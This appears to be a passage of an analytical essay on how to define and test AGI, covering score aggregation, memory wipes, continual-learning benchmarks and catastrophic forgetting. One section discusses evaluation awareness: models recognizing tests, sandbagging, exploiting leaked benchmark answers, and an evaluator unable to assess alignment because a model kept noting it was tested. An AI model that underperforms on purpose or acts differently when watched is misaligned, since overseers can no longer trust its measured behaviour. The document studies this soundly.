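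Both Metaculus questions also require the system to be "unified", so a developer can't just combine a separate chess program, translator and robot arm. The system must, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while building the car.

When a question requires several conditions, its date is the date the last one is met. If a system passed the exams in 2026 but no robot could build the Ferrari until 2032, the date for the harder question would be 2032. A forecast therefore depends mostly on whichever condition the forecasters expect to take longest, which may be one they don't consider very important for intelligence.

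Exact thresholds don't remove all judgement either. According to Manifold, the harder question can be settled by a demonstration, by a credible statement from the developers, or by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The developers' statement could therefore be enough even if outsiders had not repeated the tests.

### How many people would pass

Requiring a pass in every ability can exclude most people. If the ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them, as with Google DeepMind's ten faculties.

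To see how much correlation helps, suppose that each ability is a standardized, normally distributed score and that every pair has a correlation of 0.5. One way to produce this is

$$x_i = \frac{g + e_i}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $g$ is a general factor shared by all ten abilities and $e_i$ is peculiar to ability $i$. All eleven quantities are independent and have the same normal distribution, centred on zero. A person is above the median in ability $i$ if $g + e_i > 0$, which is the same as $e_i > -g$. To be above the median in all ten, they need $-g$ to be smaller than every one of the ten $e_i$. Since $-g$ has the same distribution as the others, each of the eleven numbers is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance is therefore 1 in 11.

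That is about a hundred times as many people as under independence, but ten people in eleven still fail, and it would be strange to conclude that they all lack general intelligence. Fewer people fail if the floors are lower. But even with each floor at the 5th percentile, about 40% of people would fall below at least one if the abilities were independent. With correlated abilities the share would be smaller.

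Strict averages have a similar problem. A person who has been deaf from birth might score zero, or close to it, for auditory processing. With a zero there, both the geometric mean and a rule that uses the lowest score would give them 0% overall, however good they were at everything else. An equally weighted arithmetic mean would give them up to 90%, which seems more sensible. Anyone who wants a zero in memory storage to be disqualifying needs to explain why memory is different from hearing.

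### Whether the abilities depend on one another

Reynolds offers such a reason. He borrows the idea of a homeostatic property cluster from the philosophy of science, meaning a group of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. The members of a biological species, for example, share many traits because they reproduce with one another and have common ancestors. A member can lack some of the usual traits, and there can be borderline cases.

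On this account, general intelligence is a set of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them working when conditions change. For example, a person whose working memory suffers under stress can rely more on what they already know. Memory storage matters more than speed because a system that retains nothing can't build on its experience, however fast it is.

Reynolds therefore wants to measure stability as well as ability. He proposes three scores between 0 and 1:

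- Profile stability $P$ measures whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when the examiner rewords the questions, removes its tools or lets some days pass.
- Durable learning $D$ measures how much of what the examiner taught it the system retains in fresh sessions one, three and seven days later.
- Error correction $E$ measures whether the system makes fewer mistakes when it gets feedback and can try again.

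He combines them with a geometric mean:

$$C = (P \times D \times E)^{1/3}$$

A system that scores 0.9 for both profile stability and error correction but 0.2 for durable learning gets about 0.55, compared with an ordinary average of 0.67. Reynolds suggests calling a system "general-purpose" only if its weighted ability score is above 90%, its stability score is above 0.9, and each of the three parts meets a minimum based on human performance. He stresses that these thresholds are only illustrations. The imaginary system without memory storage would pass the first requirement with 93% but fail the other two because its durable learning would be zero. The extra requirements deal with the problem far better than his weights do.

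Hendrycks and colleagues also think that abilities depend on one another, and they compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest components. This comparison fits the lowest-score rule better than it fits their own total, because failing at one ability lowers that total by at most 10 percentage points.

GPT-5's scores show little of this dependence. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing despite a zero for memory storage, so it evidently didn't need to retain anything between sessions to do well on those tests. A project lasting several weeks might require that, but the battery has few such tasks.

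Reynolds reports no experiments, but he makes predictions that could settle the question. He expects that among models with equal reasoning scores, those with poor durable learning will do much worse on new reasoning problems after a break of 72 hours. This seems doubtful for a model with fixed weights, which starts every session from the same state and so should reason about as well after the break as before it. He also predicts, more plausibly, that better durable learning will help a system plan and use tools over long periods more than it helps with single factual questions. If researchers improved a system's memory and found no such difference, that would count against his view that memory holds the other abilities together.

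### One number or ten

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total score "could be misleading". For example, they say a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities along with the total. Fourati agrees that no single number, including his own, can fully capture general intelligence.

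For most practical purposes, the ten separate scores are more useful than the total. A company that wants a system to transcribe meetings needs to know how well the system processes audio, and it can learn almost nothing about that from a total of 57%. Readers can also choose their own weights for the ten scores, which they cannot do if a developer publishes only the total.

A list of marks is not enough to decide whether a system is AGI without a rule for combining them. Two people could look at the same ten marks and disagree because they were using different unstated rules. A developer could also choose the most flattering rule after seeing the results. GPT-5's combined score could have been anything from 0% to 64%, depending on the rule. If a law or contract refers to AGI, somebody has to set the rule in advance, even if the examiner publishes every mark.

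Averaging the scores while requiring a minimum score for each ability seems the most reasonable of these rules. The average rewards breadth, and the minimums prevent a system from passing if it lacks an ability entirely. Somebody would still have to justify each minimum separately. Requiring a system to remember a client's request the next day, for example, is much easier to defend than failing it for drawing circles slowly with a mouse.

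## Whether a system can pass without memory, self-knowledge or further learning

A minimum score for memory is useful only if the test can detect memory. Ordinary exam questions usually can't, because a candidate can answer each one without remembering the others.

### Questions that stand on their own

The argument that a system without memory could pass a broad exam has five steps:

1. Each item is self-contained, so a candidate can answer it without information from any other item.
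2. Each item fits in the system's context window.
3. The examiner marks each item separately and adds up the marks.
4. A system that loses everything after each item therefore gets the same score as one that remembers.
5. The total therefore gives no information about any ability that carries information from one item to another.

Let $x_i$ be the $i$-th item and $m_{i-1}$ everything the system has kept from earlier items. A system that remembers gives the answer $f(x_i, m_{i-1})$. If the examiner resets the system after each item, it gives $f(x_i, m_0)$, where $m_0$ is its state at the start of the exam, including everything it learned in training. If the correct answer depends only on $x_i$, the system can get it right without remembering earlier items.

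Most exam questions are self-contained in this sense, and they can be long or hard. The card-sorting task is self-contained if the examiner treats all the tries at finding the rule as one item, but wiping the system's memory after every try would make the task impossible. So a battery of self-contained items can measure in-context learning, but only within an item.

Whether an item fits in the context window depends on the model. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low reading score partly to its small window, which made long documents difficult. As windows grow, more tasks fit into a single session. A week of correspondence might be too long for one model's window, so that it needs notes, but fit easily into the next model's.

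A system without memory can pass a test even if its answers are marked together. Humanity's First Exam, the reliability test on Kaggle, has a strict score that requires correct answers to all four versions of a question, but a system can still work out each answer separately. It needs memory only when the correct answer depends on something that happened earlier, for example if it has to continue a story and keep the names it gave the characters yesterday.

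The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the two systems get the same score. People often improve with practice on a type of puzzle, and a system that learned from the first twenty puzzles might do better on the next twenty, even though every puzzle was self-contained. It would then beat a copy of itself whose memory the examiner kept erasing. Memory may therefore affect the score, but the argument still proves that a system can get full marks without it, so a passing score is not evidence of memory.

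An even simpler system could pass. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that a large enough look-up table could handle any task done through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He makes the argument in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a 2026 post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. If each question is self-contained, a table covering 1,000 possible questions needs 1,000 entries. If an answer can depend on everything the examiner has asked so far, the table needs an entry for every possible sequence of questions, which is about a billion entries for an exam of only three questions. Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant, and he is right that questions about earlier questions don't rule out an unintelligent system, but they make it much harder to build one that passes.

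### Wiping the system between questions

The argument suggests a check that an examiner could add to any battery, although none of the definitions discussed so far includes it. The examiner gives the same system the whole battery twice. In one run the system keeps whatever it would normally keep, such as an open session, saved notes or changes to its weights. In the other run the examiner restores the system's starting state before every item by clearing the window, deleting the notes and reloading the original weights. The items, their order and the available tools stay the same. The result is

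$$D = S_{\text{kept}} - S_{\text{wiped}}$$

where $S$ is the total score in each run.

Suppose one system remembers earlier sessions and gets 90% of every kind of item right. A second remembers nothing from earlier sessions but gets 95% of self-contained items right. The examiner has two batteries of 100 items each. The first has only self-contained items, and the second has 80 of them plus 20 about things the examiner told the system on an earlier day, which the system could not guess.

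| Battery | System | Score with memory kept | Score with wipes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All self-contained | Remembers | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| All self-contained | Forgets | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| 20 delayed questions | Remembers | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| 20 delayed questions | Forgets | 76 | 76 | 0 |

The forgetful system scores 5 marks higher than the other on the self-contained test battery but 14 marks lower on the mixed one. Anyone who saw only the self-contained scores would choose the wrong system for a job that lasts more than a day.

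A difference of zero can mean that the battery contains nothing that requires memory, or that the system has no memory to use. To tell which, the examiner needs at least one candidate who is known to remember, such as a person. Human memory can't be wiped, but the examiner can give the delayed questions to one group who attended the earlier session and another who did not.

The examiner also has to repeat both runs, because scores vary by chance. If a system has a 90% chance of getting each of 100 items right, independently of the others, two runs will typically differ by about $\sqrt{2 \times 100 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 4$ marks by chance alone. The system can score lower when it keeps material from earlier items, if what is left in the context window distracts it. If it scores clearly higher, the examiner can delete only the notes, or restore only the weights, to find out which the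 system relied on.

The battery of Hendrycks and colleagues tests delayed recall, so a system that remembers would score higher than one whose memory is wiped. Its tasks include repeating an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, describing the main conflict in a film from last weekend, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed during the week. Linking things, such as a face with a name or a client with a preference, is worth 4% of the total score, recalling the gist of stories and events 3%, and exact recall another 3%. Apart from lucky guesses, a wiped system gets none of this 10%, so it cannot reach the 100% that the definition requires. It could pass only if somebody lowered the pass mark and set no minimum for memory.

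Even these tasks measure memory across sessions only if the examiner ends the session. Waiting a few hours makes recall harder for a person, but not for a model that still has the address in its context window.

### Long contexts, search and notes

Hendrycks and colleagues coined the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that use a system's strong abilities to make up for its weak ones. They worry that these create a brittle illusion of general ability and lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive.

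One workaround is to put everything the system might need into a very long context window, as programmers do with entire codebases. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails for tasks that depend on days or weeks of accumulated information. In the standard design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the length. Processing an office's correspondence for a year of 250 working days would take about 62,500 times as many comparisons as processing one day's. Some newer designs need fewer comparisons, but the model still has to find the relevant line among everything else.

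The other workaround is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the window. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall facts it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experiences that it keeps up to date.

Search can also change what a test measures. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examines a science benchmark on which AI agents could find the papers that the questions came from. Answers that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, while the others averaged 0.403. Removing access to the answers lowered the score by 0.447. A high score with access reflects how well the agents could find a paper, and is much weaker evidence that they could have worked out the result themselves.

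A defender of these systems can reply that anything that writes notes and finds them again does remember. Clark and Chalmers (1998) make a similar argument about people in *The Extended Mind*. They imagine a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so the address counts as one of his beliefs even before he looks it up.

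Hendrycks and colleagues can't object to notes just because they are outside the main model. They suggest that a long-term memory could take the form of a low-rank adapter, a small set of additional numbers that software trains while the original weights stay fixed. The adapter changes a table of weights $W$ into

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow table and $A$ is a short, wide one. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, but an adapter with a width of 8 needs only 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. A developer can remove the adapter as easily as someone can delete a file.

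More importantly, a change to the weights can affect every answer, whereas a note helps only if the software retrieves it at the right time. Suppose the accountant's assistant has a note that the bakery wants its reports in euros. If the accountant asks for "the Hartley report", using the name of the bakery's owner, a search for "Hartley" may not find the note. A human assistant who knew the owner would know she meant the bakery.

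It therefore seems best to score a system on what it remembers and applies, however it stores the information, and to publish which aids it had. If a system with notes applies a client's preferences for weeks as reliably as a person, there is little reason to deny it credit. The people in the comparison group should have the same aids, because almost anyone with a notebook could score close to 100% on repeating an address.

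### High test scores in people with amnesia

A few people have lived in a condition close to that of a wiped system. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from the brain of Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation, but he soon forgot it. *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes a 1955 examination at which he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. His IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation. On a separate memory scale, which also has an average of 100, he scored 67.

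This is expected, because intelligence tests consist mostly of self-contained items, and Molaison could keep a question in mind long enough to answer it. Some people might conclude that general intelligence doesn't require forming new memories, and it would certainly be strange to say that Molaison stopped being intelligent after his operation. David Duffy, another reader who commented on the Daily Nous post, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that causes severe memory loss, and doesn't think such a deficit rules out general intelligence.

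But his IQ did not show that he would need care for the rest of his life. The usual assumption that someone with a high score can remember what happened yesterday was false for him, and it can be false for a language model. The separate memory scale detected his problem immediately, but the IQ score did not include that result.

Molaison had 27 years of learning before his operation, much as a model has its training, and his score depended on vocabulary and arithmetic he had learned in that time. He could also still acquire some skills. When Brenda Milner later asked him to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, he improved over three days, although he didn't remember having done it before. A model with fixed weights and no notes doesn't improve even in this way.

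Molaison's case shows that someone can reason well without forming new lasting memories of events. But Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching a healthy adult, and the case doesn't show that this is possible without such memories. Molaison could not have looked after a client's accounts from one week to the next, and neither could a system with the same limitation. There is less reason to exclude such a system under a looser definition that requires only some general form of intelligence.

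### General ability without goals or a self

Molaison still knew his name and remembered much of his childhood. Some writers think a system could be generally capable without any such self-knowledge, and without lasting goals.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each perform limited tasks, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. Some of these services develop and improve others. He argues that the collection could eventually perform practically any task at or above the human level, although none of the services would need a model of itself or a goal beyond its current task. He also distinguishes learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what he can already do. AI developers can separate the two by training a system in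 one place and using a copy that no longer learns somewhere else.

Drexler's proposal still needs learning, which the services that develop other services would do. The collection of services could use experience from millions of users to release a better translator next month, even if today's translator forgot every document. The collection would fail a definition like the one on Metaculus, which requires a single unified system. In a project that lasts a year, a person or a service would also have to keep track of the plan, and a service that did so would begin to look like the lasting agent that Drexler wants to avoid.

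Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in a 2026 commentary in *Nature* that current language models are already AGI. According to Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the university, they judge general intelligence by breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and by depth within each. They describe three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation, the next is medal-winning olympiad results and PhD-level problem solving, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They think the best models have reached the lower two levels, which is all anyone demands of a person.

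They accept that models don't form independent goals, but reply that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They also reject the objection that models need far more examples than children do. They say a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year.

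The chess comparison is a good argument that slow learners can be competent, but it doesn't cover a player who can no longer learn at all and will make the same mistake against the same opponent next week. Will Conner, another reader of Daily Nous, thinks general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly, and he complains that the paper mostly asserts the opposite. Daniel Story points out that the paper defines AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, then dismisses requiring some human abilities as anthropocentric. Memory raises the same problem, since recalling yesterday's meeting is a cognitive task that almost every adult can do.

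Yuan and Chua use the image of the oracle for the opposite purpose, arguing that prediction and memory without active learning towards a goal produce only "an inert oracle". They add that memory without prediction is just a database, and that prediction without memory soon stops matching reality. They have no experiments to support this, while Chen and colleagues can at least cite what models have achieved. The disagreement is largely about whether "intelligence" means giving good answers or managing one's own affairs, and a longer exam would not resolve it.

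### Recognizing a test

Situational awareness needs a separate argument, because wiping a system's memory between test items doesn't remove what it learned about itself in training. Scores on the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues give no information about situational awareness, because none of the tasks requires it.

Self-contained questions can test at least part of a model's self-knowledge. The Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) has seven components, including one that tests whether models can tell if a short text comes from a test or from real use. Asking a model to describe itself is much less informative. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) warns against taking such descriptions at face value, because developers train models on a large share of human writing, including many descriptions of what it is like to be someone. Salvaggio (2026) raises a broader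 objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. He says a model that passes the bar exam "behaves as if it knows the law", and that calling this knowledge assumes something the exam did not show.

There is better evidence for one kind of situational awareness, recognizing a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark. The model's score for each record was the share of its answers that pointed to a test.

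They reported the results as AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher score than a randomly chosen real record, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. In all three families of commercial models, the newest model did best. In 2025, Needham and colleagues used 1,000 records from 61 sources and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents. The two sets of records differ, so the overall scores are not directly comparable.

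These results probably overstate how often models notice tests unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. Some of the clues are also unrelated to testing. All the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the distinction inside six models whose weights are public. They used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues (2025), one of each pair telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity in the two cases:

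$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\right)$$

Here $a(x)$ is a list of numbers describing the activity in one layer of the model at the last token of prompt $x$. If the activity for a new prompt points in the direction of $v$, the model is processing that prompt more like real use.

In the best layer of each model, this measure separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7, though differences in subject and style may account for some of the separation. Yet when Heidari and colleagues had another model read 3,000 answers from each of the six, it found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them. Pushing the internal activity of some of the models towards the "evaluator" side made them write about tests more often, so the direction does affect what they write. An examiner can't assume that a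 model is unaware of a test just because it doesn't mention one.

### How recognition changes a score

A model that recognizes a test could do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and so appear to be below the threshold for AGI. It could also do better by exploiting the fact that somebody wrote the questions and kept the answers. If a model gets a share $a$ of the items right when it recognizes a test and $b$ when it does not, and it recognizes a share $r$ of them, its score is

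$$S = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

Suppose a system recognizes 90% of the items as test questions and gets 95% of those right, but only 80% of the rest. It scores 93.5%, 13.5 points more than it would on similar work that didn't look like a test. Passing a test with a 90% pass mark would then be a poor guide to how the system performs in an office.

The effects measured so far on tests of ability are not always this large. Li and colleagues cite the results of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, as an example of a model exploiting its knowledge that it was being tested. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic reports finding 11 unintended solutions in one set-up. After the company blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.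 Some of the 11 may not have involved test recognition, since a model can come across a leaked answer by accident.

The problem seems more serious for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model lies or follows harmful instructions. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Even for these tests, a single rate of awareness can mislead. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models think about tests in several ways, which affect their behaviour differently, and that researchers should report each one.

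People also know when they are sitting an exam, and many try harder because of it. So if a model can tell it is being tested, the comparison with people is unfair only when the model's performance changes more than a person's would. An examiner can only find that out by giving the model similar tasks taken from real work, with nothing in them to suggest a test.

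## Testing for memory and learning over time

In a continuity test, something that happens on one day has to matter on a later day. Advocates of continuity consider it important for different reasons, and what the examiner should look for depends on the reason.

### Learning from little experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet judges a system by how efficiently it learns, and he separates the learner from the skill it produces. Software that trains game-playing programs is a learner, and a finished chess program is its product. The chess program may be superb at chess but unable to learn anything else, so Chollet attributes the intelligence to the training software. A language model with fixed weights resembles the chess program, except that it can still learn within its context window.

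In simplified form, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

$$\text{expected value of}\quad \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Skill is the level the system reaches. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the new, relevant information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the test differs from the practice. Chollet then weights each task by its value and averages over all tasks.

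Suppose two assistants learn a client's accounting procedure, and both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.1, but the first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.8. Multiplying skill by difficulty and dividing by the sum of priors and experience gives the first a score of 0.45 / 0.3 = 1.5 and the second a score of 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5.

Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs. If $H(s)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s$, the basic version of generalization difficulty is

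$$GD = \frac{H(\text{test solution} \mid \text{practice solution})}{H(\text{test solution})}$$

The numerator is the length of the shortest program that turns the simplest perfect solution to the practice problems into one that is good enough for the test. If the practice solution already works in the test, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit. A fuller version also accounts for what the system could do at the start, so developers can't get credit by building in the answer.

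No general method can find the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. Chollet's ARC puzzles are a practical substitute. In each one, the system sees a few examples of an unfamiliar rule and has to apply it. The puzzles have produced plenty of data about learning within a puzzle or, in the latest edition, within a game, but neither they nor the formula test memory from one day to the next. For simplicity, Chollet assumes that the system starts each task with a blank state, so a system that learned quickly and forgot everything overnight could score very well. He says the formula could be extended to lifelong learning.

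*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, treats efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the everyday concept means only that. Chollet's most useful idea for a test of continuity is to measure how much teaching a system needs as well as how well it finally performs.

### Getting better at a job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. Language models don't improve in this way, so he thinks they can't replace most employees, even if they start out better than the average person.

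He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, and it did not improve over the months, whereas his human editors' work did. He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, a method that would teach nobody to play, however detailed the notes became.

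Patel found that a model's suggestions improved after he rewrote a few paragraphs in the same session, but the gains disappeared when the session ended. Summaries helped only partly. A coding assistant sometimes undid an improvement it had worked out with him, because its summary left out the reason for the change.

Patel's argument rests on his own experience with the models of mid-2025, with no controlled comparison. His saxophone example also favours his argument, because playing depends on physical skill that is hard to put into words, and a lot of office work is easier to write down. A developer could perhaps have trained a model on his past edits. Patel replies that his editors improved without anybody building a training programme for each part of their job.

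The disagreement depends on how much of what an employee learns can be written down in notes, and researchers can test this. Patel himself expected a solution eventually, and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Copies of such a system could pool what they learned in different jobs, and he thought the result might soon be a superintelligence.

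### Keeping a picture of the situation

Yuan and Chua connect their three requirements in a repeating cycle of memory, prediction and active learning, which means choosing actions that improve the system's understanding as well as serve its goals. They describe the first part of the cycle with two equations:

$$m_t = C(m_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad z_t = S(m_t, x_t, g_t)$$

The system combines its old memory $m_{t-1}$ with a new observation $x_t$ to form the memory $m_t$. It then uses that memory, the observation and its current goal $g_t$ to estimate the situation $z_t$, including the objects and people involved and what they might do. Before acting, it simulates the results of each available action. This requires knowledge of causes, because pushing a barometer's needle down won't make it rain, even though a falling barometer is a good sign of rain.

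Yuan and Chua propose three tests. In the Apple Test, the system predicts what happens when someone lets go of an apple, and extends the prediction to unfamiliar objects. In the Game Test, it works out the rules of a new game by playing, without a full manual. If water is deadly in one level and harmless in the next, it has to revise its rule. In the False-Belief Test, it has to understand that someone who didn't see an object move may look for it in the old place.

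An examiner could ask about the apple or the false belief in a single self-contained question, so a system without persistent memory could pass both. The Game Test requires learning, but a system could do all of that learning in one session. Yuan and Chua also give five criteria, which include keeping track of objects that are out of sight and condensing a long history into lessons. These are closer to what a continuity test needs. But Yuan and Chua set no pass mark, and without results, situation perception remains an argument about what AI lacks.

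### A test that lasts a week

An examiner could test most of these requirements with the following procedure:

1. Before any teaching, test the system on the new material and on a range of skills it already has. The material should be invented, such as the bookkeeping rules of a fictional company, so that the system cannot know it from training.
2. Teach the material in one session, with corrections, and test it immediately.
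3. End the session and give the system several days of unrelated work.
4. Test the material in a new session, without a reminder.
5. Set a different task in which the lesson would help, such as finding an error in another company's accounts, without pointing out the connection.
6. Repeat the test of old skills.

The immediate test separates two kinds of failure. Burnell and colleagues classify a failure to take in new knowledge as a failure of learning, and the later loss of something successfully learned as a failure of memory. The examiner can calculate how much of the improvement survives:

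$$\text{retention} = \frac{S_{\text{delayed}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{immediate}} - S_{\text{before}}}$$

If the system scores 20% before the lesson, 80% immediately afterwards and 65% a week later, its retention is 45/60, or 75%.

A second copy of the system should go through the same work and tests without the lesson. It might still improve from the other work or from repeating the tests, and the examiner should subtract that improvement from the first copy's gain. People in the comparison group should follow the same schedule with the same aids. Reynolds's measure of durable learning covers the delayed test, but not the transfer to another task or the check on old skills.

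### How new learning can damage old skills

The last step is necessary because a neural network can lose old skills when it learns new ones. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), research in 1989 showed that successive updates to shared weights could overwrite earlier knowledge.

A network with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Its answer to an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is

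$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose the first lesson leaves both weights at 1, so the network correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). The second lesson requires the answer 3 for the input (1, 0). Only $w_1$ affects that answer, so training raises $w_1$ to 3. The network now answers correctly for (1, 0), but its answer for (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 4.

The model could have learned to answer both questions correctly, with weights of 3 and −1, but training on the second question alone does not change $w_2$. With replay, which mixes some old questions into the new lesson, training can find weights that work for both. Other methods discourage changes to weights that are important for old skills, or train only an adapter.

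Storing notes doesn't change a model's weights, but it can cause a similar problem. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store written instructions and found that an instruction that helped with one family of programming tasks could make the agent worse at another.

Agents did 12 rounds of code repair in which the same families of tasks kept returning. Sorting the stored instructions by family, and retrieving only those for the current family, raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816 with the instructions unchanged. In 27 further comparisons with tasks in random order, sorted memory beat one shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so shared memory did slightly worse than no updating. The agents also tested each proposed instruction before storing it, which is much easier for code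 than for advice about a client.

### Experiments with notes, retrieval and long contexts

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four places where an agent can keep experience: its context window, saved internal activity, an external store, and its weights. Most of the recent experiments on realistic tasks cover only the context window and external stores.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most informative test of memory and learning over time, because it compares each system with a copy that cannot use earlier experience. It contains sequences of related problems in six fields, including programming, sales forecasting and poker. In one sequence, the system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with confusing labels. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for some other products.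 The system may make up to 15 searches per question and scores more for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and change formats, making some of that knowledge wrong.

The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement each system achieved:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with history}} - \bar r_{\text{without history}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without history}}}$$

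If the maximum score is 1, a system that averages 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The best system's gain was also about 25%. The table shows results for two models with different ways of keeping experience.

| What the system keeps | Model | Normalized gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
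| Whole conversation | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Memories that software extracts and retrieves | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| A growing playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole conversation works better than dedicated memory systems. The results for notes and the playbook support this, but with GPT-5.4, retrieval and keeping the whole conversation produced nearly the same gain. The difference between them is much smaller than the uncertainty on each figure, which is several percentage points.

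The highest score is also weak evidence of memory across sessions. A system that keeps the whole conversation can still read it, like the accountant's assistant while Monday's session is open. The scores of the notes and retrieval systems are better evidence of persistent memory.

The systems often held on to mistaken early beliefs despite feedback. They also failed to use the hidden pattern in a set of disease studies, though experts had confirmed it could be learned. Using its notes, Sonnet carried knowledge over well when conditions changed but was slower to adapt to new information, a difference that a single score would hide.

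*Continual Learning Exam* resembles a career more closely. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same job. In one task, an engineer reviews fixes to a processor design, tests them, and eventually writes to customers about the remaining faults. An agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. It keeps its notes and skills from one task to the next, but its weights stay fixed.

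Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, the best of 17 combinations of model and software, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one attempt at each. With feedback and a second attempt, it passed 47.7% and finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. Across the 17 combinations, the median pass rate with feedback fell from 62.5% for the first assignment to 8.3% for all five.

The agents may have learned something despite these low scores. Each assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and an agent fails if it misses one. After a failure, all later assignments in that task also count as failed. An agent that learned nothing but had a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46% of all assignments and complete 24% of the tasks, close to the best result. The real assignments get harder and draw on earlier work, so Opus 5 may well have learned something.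 The researchers acknowledge that measuring how much would require repeating the exam with the agent's memory reset before every task. Old files also remain available within a task, so an agent can sometimes look up its earlier work instead of remembering it.

Neither experiment tested systems that change their weights as they work. Asawa and colleagues note that researchers usually test methods for updating weights on predicting text, absorbing facts or learning a new task from a prepared training set. Those tests don't show whether a system gets better at a job by doing it. The kind of learning that Patel, Yuan and Chua most want therefore has the least evidence from realistic work.

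### METR's time horizon

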